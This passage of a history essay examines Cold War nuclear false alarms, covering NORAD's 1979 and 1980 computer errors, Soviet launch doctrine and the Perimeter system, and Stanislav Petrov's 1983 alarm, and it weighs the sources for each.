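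Allied governments heard a more accurate version than American newspaper readers did. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO, officials explained that NORAD had sent out part of a recorded test scenario by mistake. (They also got something wrong. They told the allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, and the political scientist Scott Sagan later found that there had been no such alert.)

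Who was responsible depends on whether the cause was a wrong tape or a failed test. If someone loads the wrong tape, a commander can retrain that person and write a stricter rule. The tape story did not explain why anyone was testing attack software on the computers that were guarding the country. Senator Gary Hart asked about this when he visited NORAD that December. His briefers said NORAD had recognised the problem earlier and requested a separate computer for tests, but had not received it because of a "lack of funds".

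After the alarm, NORAD built a $16 million test centre outside the mountain. Hart and Goldwater found that officials approved the purchase in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18.

In his November memorandum Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone first. But test data was mistaken for real data twice the following March, each time during a test supervised by a general, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March a computer at a new radar site on the west coast treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly after receiving a mistaken instruction. Staff recognised both errors immediately and no forces reacted.

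### Brezhnev's complaint

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the November alarm in press reports and within a week sent Carter an oral message, the text of which is held by the National Security Archive. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. He told Carter that such errors had to be ruled out "not 99 but all 100 per cent". He seems to have been most alarmed by the report that neither the president nor the defence secretary had known, because it apparently meant that the world could come close to nuclear war without American leaders noticing.

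In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom doubted that Brezhnev was worried. He described the message as the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. He had some grounds for suspicion, because NATO was due to decide in December whether to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and doubts about American control of nuclear weapons could have lost the plan votes. The Dutch defence ministry had already asked Washington urgently for an explanation because it expected questions in parliament.

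Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the complaint was reasonable. In a memorandum of 16 November, which the National Security Archive has published, he asked whether Americans wouldn't be concerned about a similar Soviet alert. He also noted what his colleagues had left out of their paper, that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". He called the Pentagon's draft reply "kindergarten stuff" and proposed a short message that accepted the concern as understandable and agreed that there should be no errors.

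Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, approved the harsher version by accident and then did not want to reopen the matter. On 4 December a fairly junior official handed it to a diplomat at the Soviet embassy. The reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Two weeks later the Soviets answered that they had acted out of "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted an argument.

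Brezhnev was probably right on his main point, that nobody had informed the president and the defence secretary during the alarm. When Hart asked why, the NORAD briefers did not dispute that this had happened. They explained that they had thought almost from the beginning that the warning was very probably false. That was a good answer, and Washington could have given it to Moscow.

### Zeros and twos

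On 28 May 1980 the warning display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At almost the same time, the display at the alternate command centre in Maryland showed 9,000. The figures vanished before anyone could act, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later, on 3 June, the fault returned and lasted half an hour. The alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. This time and those that follow come from Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD staff paper (Budura 1980, in *3/6 June False Indications*).

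| Minutes after first display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the indications false |
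| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends; SAC ends its alert a minute later |

Soon after the first conference opened, the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs as having already landed. The officers reading it were unharmed and their telephones still worked, which was strong evidence of a fault. Hart and Goldwater report that the officers also noticed that the numbers followed no pattern an attacker would choose and that displays at different command posts showed different attacks. The satellites and radars again detected nothing.

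The fault was in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for other command posts. NORAD continuously sent filler messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

NORAD's own screens received their data by a different route and never showed the false numbers. Its staff could not see what they were sending out. When SAC called to ask about the missiles, NORAD could reply that it had no sign of any, but it could not explain what SAC was seeing.

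Investigators blamed an integrated circuit that cost 46 cents. The evidence for this was good but incomplete. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration as before, hoping to reproduce the error, and the false missiles appeared again. But in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been "unable to get the suspected circuit to fail again under tests", and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Two laboratories and the chip's maker examined tarnish found on the chip and decided that the tarnish was not to blame. Engineers at Ford Aerospace, a contractor, agreed but still concluded that the chip was the cause. A circuit that inserted twos would also not explain the 9,000 missiles of 28 May or the 6 that the Pentagon saw on 6 June, and Brown's report gives both figures without explaining them.

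The chip was only part of the problem. GAO concluded that NORAD had too few software checks on its outgoing messages. A better check would have caught the twos, whatever their cause, before anyone at SAC saw them.

### The bombers

SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. Brown explained to Carter that SAC did this even when it knew the data was ambiguous, because the aircraft had to escape before the first missiles arrived. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice as prudent because, after starting their engines, crews would need many more orders before a bomber attacked. No bomber left its parking place on 3 June, and SAC soon told the crews to shut down their engines but stay in their aircraft.

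The same thing happened on 6 June, when everyone already had reason to distrust the computers. NORAD had installed software to catch the error, but it didn't work in time. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and the crews again ran to their aircraft and started their engines. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false number appeared.

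Of these incidents, this one shows most clearly how planning for a surprise attack can make an error more serious. SAC's planners had assumed that an attack could arrive at any moment and that they would lose the bombers if they reacted slowly. On that assumption, it made sense to react to a number before checking whether it was correct. The reaction did little harm in June 1980, when the next step was to wait, but it would have done more in a crisis if Soviet intelligence had seen American bombers starting their engines across the country.

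Reporters at the time asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, starting a chain reaction. One official could offer no guarantee and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". On 16 June, Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin asked about the alarms. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie told him that there had been no danger of war because human judgement stood between the computers and the weapons.

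The second conference on 3 June, a threat assessment conference, is harder to defend than the bomber alert. According to Hart and Goldwater, every command post already believed the data was false, and the Pentagon duty officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically set aircraft in motion. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had judged the warning false, and it stayed in the air for several hours. The president's airborne command post, at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, had taxied into position for take-off earlier in the alarm, but a senior officer held it on the ground.

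The 6 June alarm did not lead to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). GAO lists one for that date, apparently by mistake.

### The call at three in the morning

Brzezinski told the best-known story about these alarms to Robert Gates, who published it in his 1996 memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviets had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the launch and make sure SAC was getting its aircraft off the ground. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski decided not to wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. He was one minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates wrote that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer.

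Most writers, including the National Security Archive in 2012, place the call on 9 November 1979 because of the detail about the tapes. The time of the call makes this very unlikely. The November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning if the recorded time is Washington's, where Brzezinski was, or shortly before eleven there if it is Colorado's. Some press accounts, including UPI's, have resolved the conflict by moving the alarm to 3 a.m.

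The call fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 much better. The threat assessment conference ran from about 2:49 to about 2:57 a.m., and the White House switchboard routinely connected Odom to such conferences. The National Security Archive quotes his note about that night, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". SAC's aircraft were starting their engines, which did not happen in November. A string of twos and zeros could also produce the number 2,200, although not 250. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June, while the Inter Press Service version of the article still implies November.

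No document from the time confirms that Odom telephoned Brzezinski on either date. *Missile Warning Incident*, which Brzezinski wrote to Carter within days of the June alarm, does not mention that Brzezinski received a call. NORAD had also judged the warning false several minutes before the conference in which Odom would have heard about it, so it would be odd for him to have reported an all-out attack.

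A third alarm may have contributed to the story. The Pentagon woke Odom at 4 a.m. over the supposed missile off Oregon, and Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that he could have put him and the president on the line instantly. Most likely, Brzezinski received a call in June 1980, and over the years he or Gates mixed it up with the cause of the November alarm and perhaps with Odom's experience in October. The story is weak evidence for how close the United States came to a launch, because it depends on one man's memory, retold by another, and the surviving records do not show that anyone advised the president to retaliate.

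### What officials concluded

After the November alarm, Brown told Carter that the systems had "worked as designed" and that people at every level had shown good judgement. In his covering note, Brzezinski summarised Brown's view that the system had been vindicated.

By 7 June 1980 Brown considered the situation "very serious". Bad test procedures could not explain the new alarms, which had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still trusted what he called human safeguards, the officers who compared the displays with the sensors, and told Carter there was no chance of an irreversible act. But he warned that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, and worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. He also wanted to make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

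Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, was more relaxed. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), he compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in any decision to retaliate. This is true, but the computer's warning could still prompt officials to consider retaliating.

Odom wanted larger changes. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he advised Brzezinski that the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to investigate themselves, and proposed an outside commission. The Pentagon instead assembled a panel of computer experts. Odom also compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which leaders could not reverse once they had started. He had objected the previous autumn to the option of launching under attack, and he now argued for forces that could survive a large strike and respond when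 the president chose, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

NORAD made sensible repairs, starting with the routine message, which it changed so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It added software to compare each outgoing message with the original data, and a display that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. The posts kept a telephone line open between them. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data from the sensors before alerting the crews.

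Hart and Goldwater found that before June 1980 NORAD had not recorded false messages from computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen thought there might be two or three a year. These messages were separate from the 3,703 routine missile display conferences of 1979 and early 1980, all of which had come from sensors that detected a real physical event or from changes to the sensors themselves.

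Senators Hart and Goldwater disagreed with the GAO's auditors about the cause. The senators complained that the military had to buy warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers, which they said guaranteed that the warning computers would be out of date. The GAO found no evidence that the purchasing rules had caused the alarms or the delays. It blamed divided management and the order to use unsuitable machines.

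### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents "normal", even if they are rare, because they result from how the system is built.

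Sagan applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and the June alarms fit it well. The designers had added the continuous messages to make the system more reliable, but the messages looked like attack warnings, so a fault in a cheap component could turn them into a false alarm. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the people best placed to notice the error could not see it. Sagan concluded that the false warnings came from deeper faults in the design of the command system.

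Sagan also argued, according to the National Security Archive, that defence officials were reluctant to learn from these events because they preferred to blame a chip or a careless individual, and had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof". The NORAD case provides a good deal of evidence for this. NORAD's superiors left it without a test computer until a test went wrong, and the public explanation of the November alarm was inaccurate. Brown promised that there would be no repetition, but less than four months later test data passed as real on two consecutive days.

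Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous work done with very few accidents. They explained this record with high-reliability theory, which holds that an organisation can be much safer than its parts if its leaders prioritise safety, duplicate important equipment, train people constantly and learn from mistakes.

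Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", and they denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war. Supporters of this view can point out that cross-checking worked every time. The two kinds of sensor were independent of the faulty computers, and officers who checked them reached the right answer within minutes. NORAD also learned from the first alarm, launching ten fighters in November 1979 but none in June 1980.

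GAO was less confident. In 1981 it wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 its officials testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The officials were describing the alerts, and nothing in the documents suggests that anyone was about to launch a missile.

The optimists better explain how these alarms ended, but their explanation depends on the sensors having shown no launches. Sagan pointed out that a false alert might have coincided with Soviet missile tests, which was quite possible. Less than three months before the June alarms, the Soviet training launches near the Kuril Islands had themselves set off a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980) noted in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that launches from that area were not unusual. If the chip had failed that evening,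 officers would have seen 200 missiles on one display and real launches on another. They could still have noticed that the numbers did not agree, but they could not have dismissed the alarm on the grounds that the sensors showed nothing. In a political crisis, they might also have been less willing to dismiss it.

Luck therefore played some part, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also argues. But a handful of incidents is too few to show how large that part was.

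The repairs did not stop the errors. In 1985 GAO found that NORAD was still reporting false events and that its computers and those at the other command posts still processed data differently. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system kept failing after 1980 but that the failures did not set off alerts. If he was right, NORAD and SAC had become better at ignoring false warnings but not much better at preventing them.

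## How did the Soviet Union act on warnings, and how dangerous was the Petrov alarm?

Soviet warning computers had already reported at least two nonexistent attacks when Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter in November 1979 that the United States had to rule out false alarms completely. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, pieced together the Soviet record from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

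On 13 January 1978 a senior Communist Party official visited an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To demonstrate the station, its commander ran the live computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data simulated a missile attack from China, and the station sent an alarm to every command centre above it, up to the General Staff, which ran the Soviet armed forces. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 operators were using the path of an American missile for calibration when a computer misidentified it as a real attack.

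Both errors resemble NORAD's alarms from test data, and people in both countries caught the mistakes. The countries may have differed more in how they would have responded to an error nobody caught. The American war plan of October 1979 may have allowed a launch before any enemy warhead had exploded. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions on its own territory before launching. If so, a Soviet false alarm could not have started a war by itself, including the most famous one, on 26 September 1983. But some of the officers who drew up Soviet nuclear plans described them differently.

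### Why the Soviet Union chose to ride out an attack

Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of June 1941 much as Americans remembered Pearl Harbor. For *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), John Hines, a former US Army officer who had spent years analysing Soviet strategy for the American government, interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and officials. One of the designers told him that Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister until 1976, disliked the idea of retaliating after an attack because he thought it meant repeating the mistake of 1941 and waiting to be hit on the head.

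In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had little choice but to plan on striking first. Its missiles were kept unfueled, and crews needed five or six hours to fuel them and another two or three to attach the warheads. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's leading specialist on strategy, told Hines that these missiles could not be used to retaliate because an American attack would destroy them on the ground. The aim in a crisis was therefore "to stall as long as possible, but not to be late". Danilevich insisted that the political leaders never seriously discussed starting a war.

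The same slow missiles made a sudden mistake less likely. According to Podvig, special units kept the warheads in storage, and Soviet bombers never flew patrols with nuclear weapons. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, which would give them time to prepare. Unlike the American alarms of June 1980, a Soviet false alarm therefore could not set armed bombers in motion.

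By the late 1960s Soviet missiles could stand fuelled in silos for long periods, and the government had to decide what they were for. The dispute was so bitter that people in the arms industry called it the "small civil war". Two design bureaus offered rival missiles. Vladimir Chelomei's carried six warheads but had weak protection against a nearby explosion, while Mikhail Yangel's carried four but was more likely to survive. In July 1969 the Defence Council, made up of the top political and military leaders, met in the hills above Yalta to settle the dispute. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that some people still hoped in vain to destroy the United States in one blow, and that only guaranteed retaliation would deter the Americans. Brezhnev had friends on both sides and ordered both missiles to avoid a quarrel, but Keldysh won the argument about strategy.

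It is less clear what he had won. According to Podvig, a high-level commission set up to resolve the dispute recommended absorbing an attack before retaliating, and the government considered launch on warning but rejected it. General Igor Illarionov, who took notes at Yalta, told Hines that the meeting was the first serious discussion of launching before American warheads arrived.

Podvig gives two reasons for the decision to wait. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, so Moscow could expect many of its missiles to survive. The Soviet Union also had no radars near the United States comparable to the American ones in Greenland and Alaska, so its leaders would have had too little time to decide.

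The first reason is more convincing. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, estimated that Soviet radars could give as much as 15 minutes' warning, about what the Americans expected from their own radars against ICBMs. The Soviet problem was worse with missiles fired from submarines or Western Europe, but the Americans had a submarine problem too and still adopted their option.

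### From an alarm to a launch order

In peacetime, the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry out a launch order until several groups of people had acted. Podvig describes the sequence in which they would have done so.

An alarm began at a radar station or at the centre that controlled the warning satellites. A computer classified it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The alarm then went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces and finally to the General Staff. Officers at each level could add an assessment, but some alarms probably went to the top automatically, with the assessments following later.

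If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he opened a conference call over a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, who led the Communist Party and the country, along with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

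The people on the call could then issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not order a launch. Because the command committed them to little, they could have issued it on fairly doubtful evidence. It was somewhat like the American practice of sending bombers into the air under positive control, which also let leaders react to a warning and still change their minds.

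After that they would wait for confirmation of the attack, normally from instruments that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before deciding whether to launch. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry, told Podvig that they might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

The system's designers also worried about officers launching without orders. They wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be about as small as that of a catastrophic asteroid collision, but nobody could have tested whether they had achieved this.

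Soviet officers did not always obey automatic orders. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which controlled the land-based missiles. Only one centre obeyed. The others recognised the mistake and ignored the standard procedure. Their response is reassuring about the danger of false alarms, but it would have troubled a general who worried about missing a real attack.

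In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to prepare for launch from under attack. Engineers strengthened the missiles and silos so that a missile could take off after a warhead had hit a neighboring silo. According to Podvig, the leaders would still have waited for the first explosions, but no longer for the attack to end.

### Perimeter and the "Dead Hand"

If a government waits for nuclear explosions before ordering retaliation, the first of them may kill its leaders. The Soviet Union prepared for such a decapitating strike by building Perimeter, a communications system that used rockets to send the launch order. These command missiles stood in specially strengthened silos. After take-off, they would broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles, bypassing every headquarters in between. The United States had a smaller system of this kind, made up of six Minuteman missiles with radio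 transmitters.

Sources disagree about when Perimeter was ready. Vitalii Kataev, who had handled missile programmes for the Party's Central Committee, told Hines that the command missiles were operational by the late 1970s. The best-known test came later, on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) recounts that a missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and a heavy ICBM followed about forty minutes later from a silo in Kazakhstan. American satellites recorded both launches, but Western analysts saw nothing unusual in them at the time.

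The preliminary command also prepared Perimeter for use. It authorised a reserve command post to send the launch order if its officers confirmed nuclear explosions and lost contact with both the political leaders and the General Staff.

Soviet engineers designed a version of the system that could have launched the missiles without anyone's help once it was switched on, presumably in a crisis. Its sensors would have looked for the flash, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions, and if they detected an attack, it would have fired the command missiles itself. Western writers often describe the whole system this way and call it the "Dead Hand".

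Hines heard contradictory accounts of whether anyone built the automatic system. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that it existed and was still in service, though switched off. Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design it, replied that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Danilevich also said the General Staff had rejected the idea, because automation might start a war by accident. Hines concluded that the engineers had probably completed a design and perhaps tested a prototype, but he could not establish that the military had ever deployed the system.

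Podvig's evidence supports the same conclusion and is stronger because it includes Soviet documents. In the 1980s some officials proposed switching on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the Americans, to deter them from attacking the Soviet leadership. The proposal did not get enough support, and the system never operated in that mode. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, also describes a person in a hidden bunker making the final decision. Nobody has established how free that person was to refuse.

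Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who believed that someone would retaliate after their deaths had less reason to rush a launch. Albert Wohlstetter had made the same argument in 1958 about protected bombers and missiles. It applied to Perimeter only if Soviet leaders trusted the system, and there is little evidence about whether they did.

### The night of 26 September 1983

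Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. Relations with the United States were very bad. Earlier that month a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

Petrov's satellites belonged to a system called Oko, or "eye", which had entered service only the previous December. Podvig counts seven working satellites that night, while Forden and colleagues count nine. American warning satellites looked down on the Earth. Forden explains that the Soviet designers instead pointed theirs at the Earth's edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against the blackness of space. The long path through the air at that angle would also weaken sunlight reflected from clouds or snow.

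That night the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues calculated that a straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom, a large Minuteman base in Montana, would have continued almost exactly to the Sun. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but at this angle, which occurs near the equinox, high clouds could have acted as mirrors and sent a strong beam into the satellite's infrared sensor. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air to dim the beam.

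The cloud explanation is a reconstruction, which Forden and colleagues called a guess. It fits the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had processed the signal wrongly in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues also point out that the following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, as engineers would do if reflections had been the problem.

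*The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) draws on a book by the journalist David Hoffman to describe the Petrov alarm. A siren sounded, and a wall panel lit up with the word "launch". The computer reported one missile from the United States and rated the reliability of the report as high. Within minutes it reported more, five in all by most accounts, and the panel changed to "missile attack". The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong.

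But the operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and they saw no missiles in it. Petrov telephoned the early-warning army's command post and reported that the alarm was false.

He later gave three main reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely despite the tension. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve a huge number of missiles, and as he put it, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also did not fully trust Oko, which was new and had a history of false alarms.

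RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, adds that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Petrov could not have learned much from this in the first few minutes, because the radars could not have detected real ICBMs until they were about halfway to their targets.

### What rests on Petrov's word

Almost everything known about what happened inside the room comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, including the crew's panic, the order in which the warnings appeared, and the reasons for his decision. Journalists have quoted one another ever since, so the repetition of a detail does not add evidence for it. For example, his remark about "a funny feeling in my gut" appears in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) and in RFE/RL's account, but it goes back to what he told Hoffman for the *Washington Post*.

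Other sources confirm the outline. In a 1993 memoir, Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence and space-warning forces, discussed the alarm, the high-level commission that investigated it and the trouble with the lighting. A semi-official Russian history also mentions such an alarm but dates it to July 1983, probably by mistake.

The investigation is harder to judge, because only Petrov's side is public. He believed that the investigators wanted to blame him so that nobody would have to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. This is plausible, because the commission reported to the defence minister and its findings embarrassed powerful people.

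"Foreigners tend to exaggerate my heroism," Petrov told an interviewer in 2004, as quoted by Russia Matters, a Harvard website on Russia. In an interview quoted in WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017), he also recalled how proud he had been to work with the latest technology, whose warning he had to contradict.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the best-known version of the story, the outcome depended on Petrov alone. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that Petrov, by his own account, broke protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says on its page *The Man Who Saved the World* that he may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war.

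Podvig disagrees with this version on three points. First, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors, because the system appears to have sent it up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff. Petrov's recollections support this. Forden and colleagues noticed that in his account the General Staff seemed to be calling him for more information, which it would hardly have done if it didn't know about the alarm. Petrov therefore told people who already had the warning that he thought it was wrong, rather than withholding it from them.

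Second, Podvig thinks someone would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov. False alarms reached the General Staff fairly often, and its officers knew the warning system was unreliable. They had dealt with the Chinese "attack" of 1978 and the calibration error of 1979 without starting the launch procedure. There is no sign that anyone above Petrov was preparing to treat this alarm as real.

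Third, if the General Staff and the political leaders had believed the alarm, the most they would have done was issue the preliminary command. They would then have waited for explosions, which would not have come. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki, although he also said it had taken "courage and guts" for Petrov to contradict the computer.

The first point is strong. The second is a reasonable guess about what officers would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing, but their records are closed. Petrov was closest to the data. People higher up had less information, and would have found it harder to dismiss the alarm if he had confidently reported that the missiles were real. The military also set up a special commission, which suggests that this alarm worried them more than most.

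The third point matters most, but it depends on whether Soviet leaders would really have waited and on the preliminary command being fairly harmless. The command would not have launched anything, but it would have removed the main physical barrier to a launch and given a reserve command post conditional authority to act. If American intelligence had noticed the increased Soviet readiness, officers in Washington might have responded with an alert of their own. These steps would have left fewer safeguards against the next mistake, though they would not have made war likely.

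Forden wrote that if the reflections that night had looked like hundreds of launches instead of five, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. Petrov would certainly have lost his best reason for doubt, which was the small number of launches. Whether the leaders would have launched depends on what their plans were.

### The officers who expected to launch sooner

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, held that the Soviet Union did rely on launch on warning. His *Mad Fiction* (2014), a review of a book on nuclear accidents, argues that neither superpower could risk absorbing an attack before retaliating, because a few warheads could have killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. The Soviet Union therefore dug deep bunkers, built the "dead hand" and copied the American policy of launch on warning. Blair thought that officials on both sides doubted these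 measures so much that in a crisis they would have preferred to strike first.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* likewise describes launch on warning as the principle behind the Soviet command system. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Soviet general who later directed the rocket forces' main research institute, lists it among the three types of nuclear strike that the Cold War produced (Dvorkin 2015). His background makes him a better witness than most, but his list does not show which type Moscow would have used.

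Blair's premise has some support from Soviet engineers. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who chaired the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, told Hines he had once calculated that the country could still launch two per cent of its missiles after a full-scale American attack. The rocket forces' own institute estimated ten per cent. The main problem was communications, and Kalashnikov said that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East. Estimates this low would have given Soviet generals a reason to launch early.

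But they did not necessarily determine the policy, because even a small surviving force could do terrible damage. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which planners expected only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers to survive, and calculated that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Danilevich told Hines that a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough.

The strongest evidence against Podvig is what the officers said about their plans. The dispute depends on the meaning of a Russian military term, *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly "retaliatory-meeting strike". Podvig takes it to mean launch from under attack, but several of the people Hines interviewed used it for something much closer to launch on warning. American officials had similar confusion over the meaning of "launch under attack".

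| Witness | Position | When Soviet missiles would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Khromov | Arms industry commission | Only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| Danilevich | General Staff strategist | After the warning system detected American launches |
| Korobushin | Rocket forces, responsible for control systems | After radar confirmed what the satellites had seen |
| Illarionov | Aide to Dmitrii Ustinov, defence minister from 1976 | In time to escape the incoming warheads |
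| Surikov | Deputy head of a missile research institute | On tactical warning, or even on strategic warning |

Korobushin, who gave the most detailed account, told Hines that his main task had been to design a system that could launch as soon as it detected an American attack. The satellites would see the missiles about 30 minutes before impact. Officers would consider the attack confirmed only once the radars had tracked the warheads, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. The leaders could then take ten minutes to decide. The order would reach every launch site in 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about a minute to get ready. By these figures, the Soviet missiles would have launched less than three minutes before the first warhead landed. Korobushin asked why the country would have spent billions of roubles on such speed if it had meant to wait.

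Podvig would answer that launching from under attack also requires speed, since the first explosions would come only minutes before the rest. We therefore can't tell from fast missiles which order their owners intended to give. American and Soviet analysts made similar mistakes when they inferred intentions from each other's weapons. The Soviet General Staff decided from satellite photographs that the Minuteman silos were too close together and too poorly protected to survive an attack, and concluded that the Americans meant to use the missiles first.

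Danilevich's testimony is harder to rebut. He had spent 26 years at the General Staff and directed the writing of its main secret manual on strategy, and a fellow general told Hines that few people in the Soviet forces knew more about these questions. Danilevich said that by the early 1980s the Soviet Union planned both for launching on data from the warning system and for launching after explosions, and he clearly distinguished the two. Hines taped this interview but reconstructed Korobushin's from notes.

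Podvig gave launch on warning a larger role in his earlier work. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006), he wrote that both superpowers apparently believed the benefits of having the option outweighed its risks, or that they could manage the risks. He also warned that a false report is especially hard to recognise because the command system behaves as it would in a real attack. Even in his 2025 paper, he accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed a launch on warning alone. After the preliminary command, the leaders could have sent the launch order without waiting for an explosion. Their procedure and judgement would have held them back, but frightened leaders can set a procedure aside.

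Danilevich's account of a 1972 exercise gives some evidence of how those leaders might have behaved. He watched Brezhnev take part in the exercise, which began with a simulated American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When officers asked him to press a button to retaliate, Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. According to Danilevich, the political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise until at least 1990. Yuri Andropov, who was in power in September 1983, had therefore probably never practised the decision as leader. Such leaders seem unlikely to have launched within ten minutes because of a computer warning, though inexperience could also have made them rely more on their generals' advice.

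### How close it came

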